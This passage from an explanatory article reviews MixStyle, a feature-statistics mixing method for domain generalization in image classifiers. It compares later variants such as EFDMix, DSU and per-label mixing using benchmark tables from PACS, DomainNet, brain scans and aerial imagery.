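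Further training could even lower accuracy. CLIP classified 97.0% of PACS images correctly with no training on PACS, but only 85.2% after ordinary training on the source domains. The successful methods mostly limit how far the network moves from its pretrained state or average its weights during training. MixStyle does neither, and the style variety it adds may be redundant for a model pretrained on many styles. It might still help on the poorly matched images, but Teterwak and colleagues found that these often show the object small in a cluttered scene, which is not a problem of style.

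### Do mixed styles count as extra domains?

A theoretical paper from 2026 uses MixStyle to create additional source domains. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, derive an upper limit on the domain generalization error, which they define as the expected error on new domains minus the average error on the training images. One term of the limit shrinks as the number of source domains $m$ grows. Up to a constant, it is

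$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m \cdot \mathrm{Inv}^2 \cdot K}}$$

$K$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the space of features, and $\mathrm{Inv}$ is larger when the domains resemble each other in that space. $\delta$ controls how often the limit may fail. If the other quantities stayed fixed, going from three source domains to six would reduce this term by about 29%.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of domains, $m$, by training a ResNet-18 on one, two and three source domains from PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG. In a fourth condition, they mixed the feature statistics of each pair of source domains, which added three mixed domains for a total of six. The error usually fell as the number of domains rose. It fluctuated when PACS photos were the target, perhaps because photos are already close to one of the source domains. The number of domains made less difference when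 Office-Home clipart was the target, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the other domains cover clipart poorly.

This is weak support for MixStyle. The stated trend covers the series from one domain to six, and most of it could come from adding real domains. The measure is also a gap between two errors, so it can shrink when the network does worse on its training images, even if it does no better on the target. The theory also assumes that the source domains are drawn independently, and a mixture of two existing domains is not a new independent one.

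### Is a difference in style enough?

Some later results fit Zhou and colleagues' expectation that MixStyle helps with changes of style but not of viewpoint. In Cha and colleagues' re-run, MixStyle raised accuracy on art, cartoon and sketch by 1.1 to 1.9 points and lowered it on photo by 0.8. On Office-Home, clipart was the only target to improve, as in the original experiments. Its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.2%, while accuracy fell by 12 points on art and by about 9 on each of the other two targets.

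DomainNet doesn't fit at all. Its domains are clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches, which differ in style at least as much as those of PACS. Yet accuracy fell on every one:

| DomainNet target | Ordinary training (%) | MixStyle (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 63.0 | 51.9 | −11.1 |
| Infographics | 21.2 | 13.3 | −7.9 |
| Paintings | 50.1 | 37.0 | −13.1 |
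| Quick drawings | 13.9 | 12.3 | −1.6 |
| Photographs | 63.7 | 46.1 | −17.6 |
| Sketches | 52.0 | 43.4 | −8.6 |

Lee, Ahn and Park (2022), in *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that MixStyle can only interpolate between styles already in the batch. Their method for video games and simulated control tasks therefore adds a second network, which learns to produce style changes that disturb the program's choice of action. A narrow range of styles could explain why MixStyle fails to help on quick drawings, but it can't explain a loss of 17.6 points on photographs.

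The number of classes might also explain the losses in the re-run, since they are larger with more classes. With hundreds of classes, a network may need colour and texture to tell similar ones apart, and MixStyle makes those cues less reliable. But MixStyle helped in person re-identification, where every person in the training set is a class. Its largest gains on the small MobileNet were on cars (4.0 points) and aircraft (3.3), where the classes look much alike. The shifts in the aircraft data included viewpoint as well as contrast, so it's also unclear how much of that gain came from handling style rather than geometry.

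MixStyle therefore seems more likely to help when domains differ in style, but a style difference doesn't guarantee a gain. The training setup also matters, perhaps more. On Office-Home, one setup produced a small gain and another a seven-point loss, with the same images and the same placement of MixStyle. Anyone using MixStyle on a new dataset would need to compare it with ordinary training there. Testing on held-out source images can show whether MixStyle lowers accuracy on familiar domains, but not whether it helps on an unfamiliar one.

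## How have later researchers changed and used MixStyle?

Permuted AdaIN (pAdaIN), a similar method by Oren Nuriel, Sagie Benaim and Lior Wolf, appeared in the same year as MixStyle. It also pairs the images of a batch at random, but it replaces each image's feature statistics with its partner's instead of blending them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. MixStyle scored 0.3 points higher on PACS and 0.2 points higher in each direction of a re-identification test, so blending made little difference there. It scored 2.0 points higher at labelling every pixel of a street scene, possibly because replacing the statistics completely destroys more detail.

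Most later variants start from an assumption in MixStyle that their authors think is wrong.

### Are the mean and standard deviation enough?

The mean and standard deviation fully describe a set of values only if the values follow a bell curve. In *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted the values of one randomly chosen channel after the first block of a ResNet-18. The values were far from a bell curve in all four PACS domains. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are, was enough to separate the domains in a t-SNE plot.

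Their method, EFDMix, therefore mixes all the values of a channel. It sorts the image's values and the partner's from smallest to largest, then blends the two smallest, the two second smallest, and so on. Each blended value goes back to the position where the image had its own value of that rank:

$$o_{(i)} = \lambda\, x_{(i)} + (1-\lambda)\, y_{(i)}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest values of the image and the partner, and $\lambda$ is the same kind of random weight as in MixStyle.

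Suppose the image has the values (9, 1, 15, 7) in a channel. One partner has (3, 3, 9, 9) and another has (11, 3, 5, 5). Both partners have mean 6 and standard deviation 3, so with $\lambda = 0$ MixStyle produces (6.6, 1.8, 10.2, 5.4) with either. EFDMix produces (9, 3, 9, 3) with the first and (5, 3, 11, 5) with the second, so it gets more variety from the same images.

Zhang and colleagues give detailed scores in *Supplementary Material to Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2022). Besides the usual PACS test with three source domains, they trained on a single domain and tested on the other three. All the scores below use random mixing:

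| Source domains and network | Ordinary training (%) | MixStyle (%) | EFDMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, ResNet-18 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| Three, ResNet-50 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| One, ResNet-18 | 46.6 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| One, ResNet-50 | 50.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 |

EFDMix scores 0.8 points higher than MixStyle with three source domains and more than 2.5 points higher with one. A fuller description of each style may matter more when there are fewer styles to mix, which could explain the larger gap. The sorting makes EFDMix slower to train. It added 0.6 hours to a 2.5-hour training run, while MixStyle added 0.1 hours.

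EFDMix's benefit is small under DomainBed's rules, where it reached 86.0% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. Its lead over MixStyle also doesn't carry over reliably to other data. It was 0.3 points ahead on the very small networks but 0.5 points behind on the aerial images described below.

The two methods also differ after the last block, res4, where MixStyle does the most harm. Adding res4 to the other three blocks lowered MixStyle's score by 7.0 points on the ResNet-18 and 6.2 on the ResNet-50, but lowered EFDMix's by only 2.6 and 0.7. This is surprising because averaging the EFDMix formula over all positions gives $\lambda\mu(x) + (1-\lambda)\mu(y)$, the same mean that MixStyle produces. Both methods therefore give the prediction layer the same means, which don't match the label, so this mismatch can't fully explain MixStyle's drop.

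The gradients may also be part of the explanation. MixStyle multiplies each channel's gradient by $\gamma_{mix}/\sigma(f)$, which becomes very large when the image's own values barely vary, while EFDMix leaves the gradient unscaled. The mismatch still seems to matter in re-identification, where adding res4 lowered EFDMix's score from 31.6 to 20.6.

### Skewness in brain scans and tissue slides

Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, also went beyond the mean and standard deviation, but in a different way. They trained a network on brain scans of 4,647 people to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease, then tested it on 3,126 people from three other collections. Style here corresponds to differences between scanners and scanning protocols, although the collections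 also differ in their patients.

Their variant mixes the skewness of two scans in the same way as the other statistics and adds a term to MixStyle's output:

$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(f, f') + 0.3\; s_{mix}\, \sigma_{mix} \left(\frac{f - \mu(f)}{\sigma(f)}\right)^{3}$$

Here $s_{mix}$ is the mixed skewness and $\sigma_{mix}$ is the mixed standard deviation. Cubing makes the term grow quickly with distance from the mean. With $s_{mix} = 0.5$, a value one standard deviation above the mean moves up by 0.15 mixed standard deviations, and a value two standard deviations above it moves up by 1.2. A second variant adds a similar term for kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are.

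The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and gives the three diagnoses equal weight:

| Training | ADNI | AIBL | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.508 | 0.575 | 0.534 |
| MixStyle | 0.476 | 0.538 | 0.518 |
| Exact matching, as in EFDMix | 0.447 | 0.582 | 0.540 |
| MixStyle with skewness | **0.519** | **0.629** | **0.540** |
| MixStyle with skewness and kurtosis | 0.508 | 0.560 | 0.538 |

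Plain MixStyle did worse than ordinary training on all three collections. One plausible reason is that the mean of a feature map reflects how much of something an image contains. Alzheimer's disease shrinks brain tissue and enlarges the fluid-filled ventricles, so some of those means may reflect the disease. Mixing them would then obscure signs needed for diagnosis as well as differences between scanners.

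The skewness variant performed better than ordinary training, and over ten runs the difference was statistically significant on ADNI and AIBL but not on OASIS-3. It is less clear that skewness caused the improvement.

The variant also mixed styles more often than plain MixStyle (in 90% of training steps rather than the usual 50%) and more thoroughly (with $\alpha = 0.7$ rather than $0.1$). The cubic term can strengthen or weaken existing lopsidedness but can't create it in a symmetric set of values, because it moves high and low values by equal amounts in opposite directions.

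Pathologists stain tissue slides to make cells visible, and the colours vary between hospitals and scanners. *FedStain* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) treats this stain colour as the style. It is designed for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images. Each hospital sends its model updates and some feature statistics to a central server. The server passes the statistics on to the other hospitals, which mix them into their own images' features with a version of MixStyle.

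On 52,571 image patches from four scanner types, exchanging skewness and kurtosis gave 88.06% accuracy, compared with 84.66% for exchanging the mean and standard deviation. But in the published algorithm, the mixed skewness replaces the mean and the mixed kurtosis replaces the standard deviation. This still only shifts and rescales the features, which changes neither their skewness nor their kurtosis, so their distribution doesn't take on the shape of another hospital's. The gain may instead come from disturbing the features more strongly.

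The experiment also can't show how much MixStyle contributes. FedStain combines it with random changes of stain colour, other image distortions and two extra training losses, and none of these are tested separately because the comparison changes only which statistics the hospitals exchange.

### Styles beyond the training images

When MixStyle is applied after the first block of a ResNet-18, which has 64 channels, a style consists of 128 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each channel. MixStyle mixes all of them with a single $\lambda$, so every new style lies on the straight line between two existing ones. For example, if an image has means of 2 and 5 in two channels and its partner has 6 and 1, MixStyle can produce means of 4 and 3, but it can't produce 6 and 5 or any mean above 6.

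Li and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar domain may differ from the training data in any direction and by any amount. Their method, DSU, needs no partner. It adds random noise to each of the image's own statistics:

$$\mu_{new} = \mu(f) + \epsilon_\mu \Sigma_\mu, \qquad \sigma_{new} = \sigma(f) + \epsilon_\sigma \Sigma_\sigma$$

$\Sigma_\mu$ measures how much a channel's mean varies across the batch, $\Sigma_\sigma$ does the same for its standard deviation, and each $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. A channel whose statistics vary more between images gets more noise, and a new style can fall outside the range of styles in the batch.

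| Training | PACS accuracy (%) | Street scenes (overlap, %) | Market1501 to Duke (mAP) | Duke to Market1501 (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0 | 37.0 | 25.8 | 26.7 |
| MixStyle | 82.8 | 40.3 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| DSU | **84.1** | **43.1** | **32.0** | **32.4** |

For the street scenes, Li and colleagues trained on frames from a video game and tested on photographs of real cities.

The noise needs to be scaled to the batch. When every channel received noise of the same fixed size, accuracy on PACS fell to 76.9%, below ordinary training. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\Sigma$ and $\Sigma$ gave 81.9%, so creating styles off the straight line between two images' styles isn't enough to beat MixStyle.

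Much of DSU's lead on PACS seems to come from where it can be applied in the network. When applied from just before res1 up to res3, close to MixStyle's placement, it scored 83.1%, only 0.3 points above MixStyle. It reached the full 84.1% only when it was also applied after the first convolution and after res4. DSU probably still works after res4 because its noise is centred on the image's own statistics, so the features still indicate the right class on average.

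DSU still depends on variety within the batch. Qi Fan and colleagues argue that such methods can't add much diversity when all the training data come from one domain (discussed in Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*). Fan's group instead multiplies each channel's mean and standard deviation by a random factor around 1, and reports significantly better object detection on unfamiliar data.

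In the single-source tests on PACS, MixStyle gained 5.1 points on the ResNet-18 and 8.1 on the ResNet-50, which counts against a strong form of this objection. But a collection of paintings or cartoons may contain more styles than a typical detection dataset. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that MixStyle could help detectors trained on synthetic images, but report no scores for it. They also warn that methods designed for classification often transfer poorly to detection, because a detector has to locate objects as well as name them.

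Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed correlated style uncertainty (CSU), a successor to DSU that adds noise correlated across channels. They correlate the noise because a change such as a darker exposure affects many channels together, which independent noise rarely imitates.

### Images with more than one style

MixStyle averages style over the whole image, even when the image shows things with different colours and textures, such as the water, ships and pavement in an aerial photograph of a harbour. Almouradi and Aptoula (2026) point out in *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* that MixStyle can therefore give the ships the dark, uniform look of open water.

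Their method computes separate statistics for each label in the image. An attention map estimates which positions belong to a label $\ell$, and the mean becomes a weighted average over those positions:

$$\mu_{\ell,c} = \sum_{h,w} A_{\ell,h,w}\, f_{c,h,w}$$

The weights $A_{\ell,h,w}$ add up to 1, and the standard deviation uses the same weights. The method pairs each image with one from another domain that shares at least one label, and each shared label has its own $\lambda$. It mixes statistics only between regions with the same label, such as water with water or ships with ships. Labels that the partner lacks keep their original statistics. The method then recombines the restyled regions according to the attention maps.

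Almouradi and Aptoula tested this on three aerial collections with six labels in common, training a ResNet-50 on two collections and testing on the third. Sensor and region play the part of style. The scores are mAP, averaged here over the labels:

| Target collection | Ordinary training | MixStyle | EFDMix | CSU | Per-label MixStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | 72.0 | **78.7** | 78.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
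| AID | 77.5 | 76.8 | 76.9 | 78.2 | **78.3** |
| DFC15 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 51.9 | 56.3 | **57.3** |
| Average | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 70.2 | **71.0** |

Plain MixStyle gained 3.0 points on average, one of its better results outside the original experiments. Separating the labels added another 1.5 points, and the best per-label version of EFDMix reached 71.5. The results for ships in the AID collection support the argument well. MixStyle lowered their score from 32.4 to 27.4, while per-label MixStyle raised it to 43.4.

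The average improvement is less certain. Scores on DFC15 varied by about four points between runs, and per-label mixing did slightly worse than plain MixStyle on UCM. Almouradi and Aptoula also adjusted some of the per-label variants by hand towards stronger mixing after the automatic search for settings. All the methods score far below the 95.4 that a network reaches when it trains on the target collection itself. The collections range in resolution from 5 centimetres to about 8 metres per pixel, and changing feature statistics can't correct for the resulting differences in the size of objects such as cars.

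### Restyling the images themselves

StyleMixDG, the method that also helped a transformer, restyles the training images before training starts. It uses AdaIN and a decoder, and takes its styles from 10,000 paintings. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, it raised the average score of a ResNet-50 trained on video-game frames from 24.78 to 39.54 on three collections of real street scenes.

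StyleMixDG's experiments are also relevant to MixStyle because they vary the source of the styles. Using 10,000 paintings helped more than making several versions of each image from only 15. Paintings with simple and complex textures worked equally well, with average scores between 32.1 and 32.2 on a ResNet-18. Paintings also worked better than styles taken from the game's own frames or from the real street scenes used for testing. MixStyle can take styles only from its training images, so a larger and more unusual set of styles might help it as well.

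It is harder to say which approach works better, because the training setups differed too much for a ranking. With a ResNet-101 trained on the same game and tested on the same German-led collection of city scenes, StyleMixDG scored 42.7, while Li and colleagues' experiments gave 40.3 for MixStyle and 43.1 for DSU. But ordinary training scored 28.7 in one study and 37.0 in the other. MixStyle is more convenient, since it needs no paintings, decoder or stored copies of the training set.
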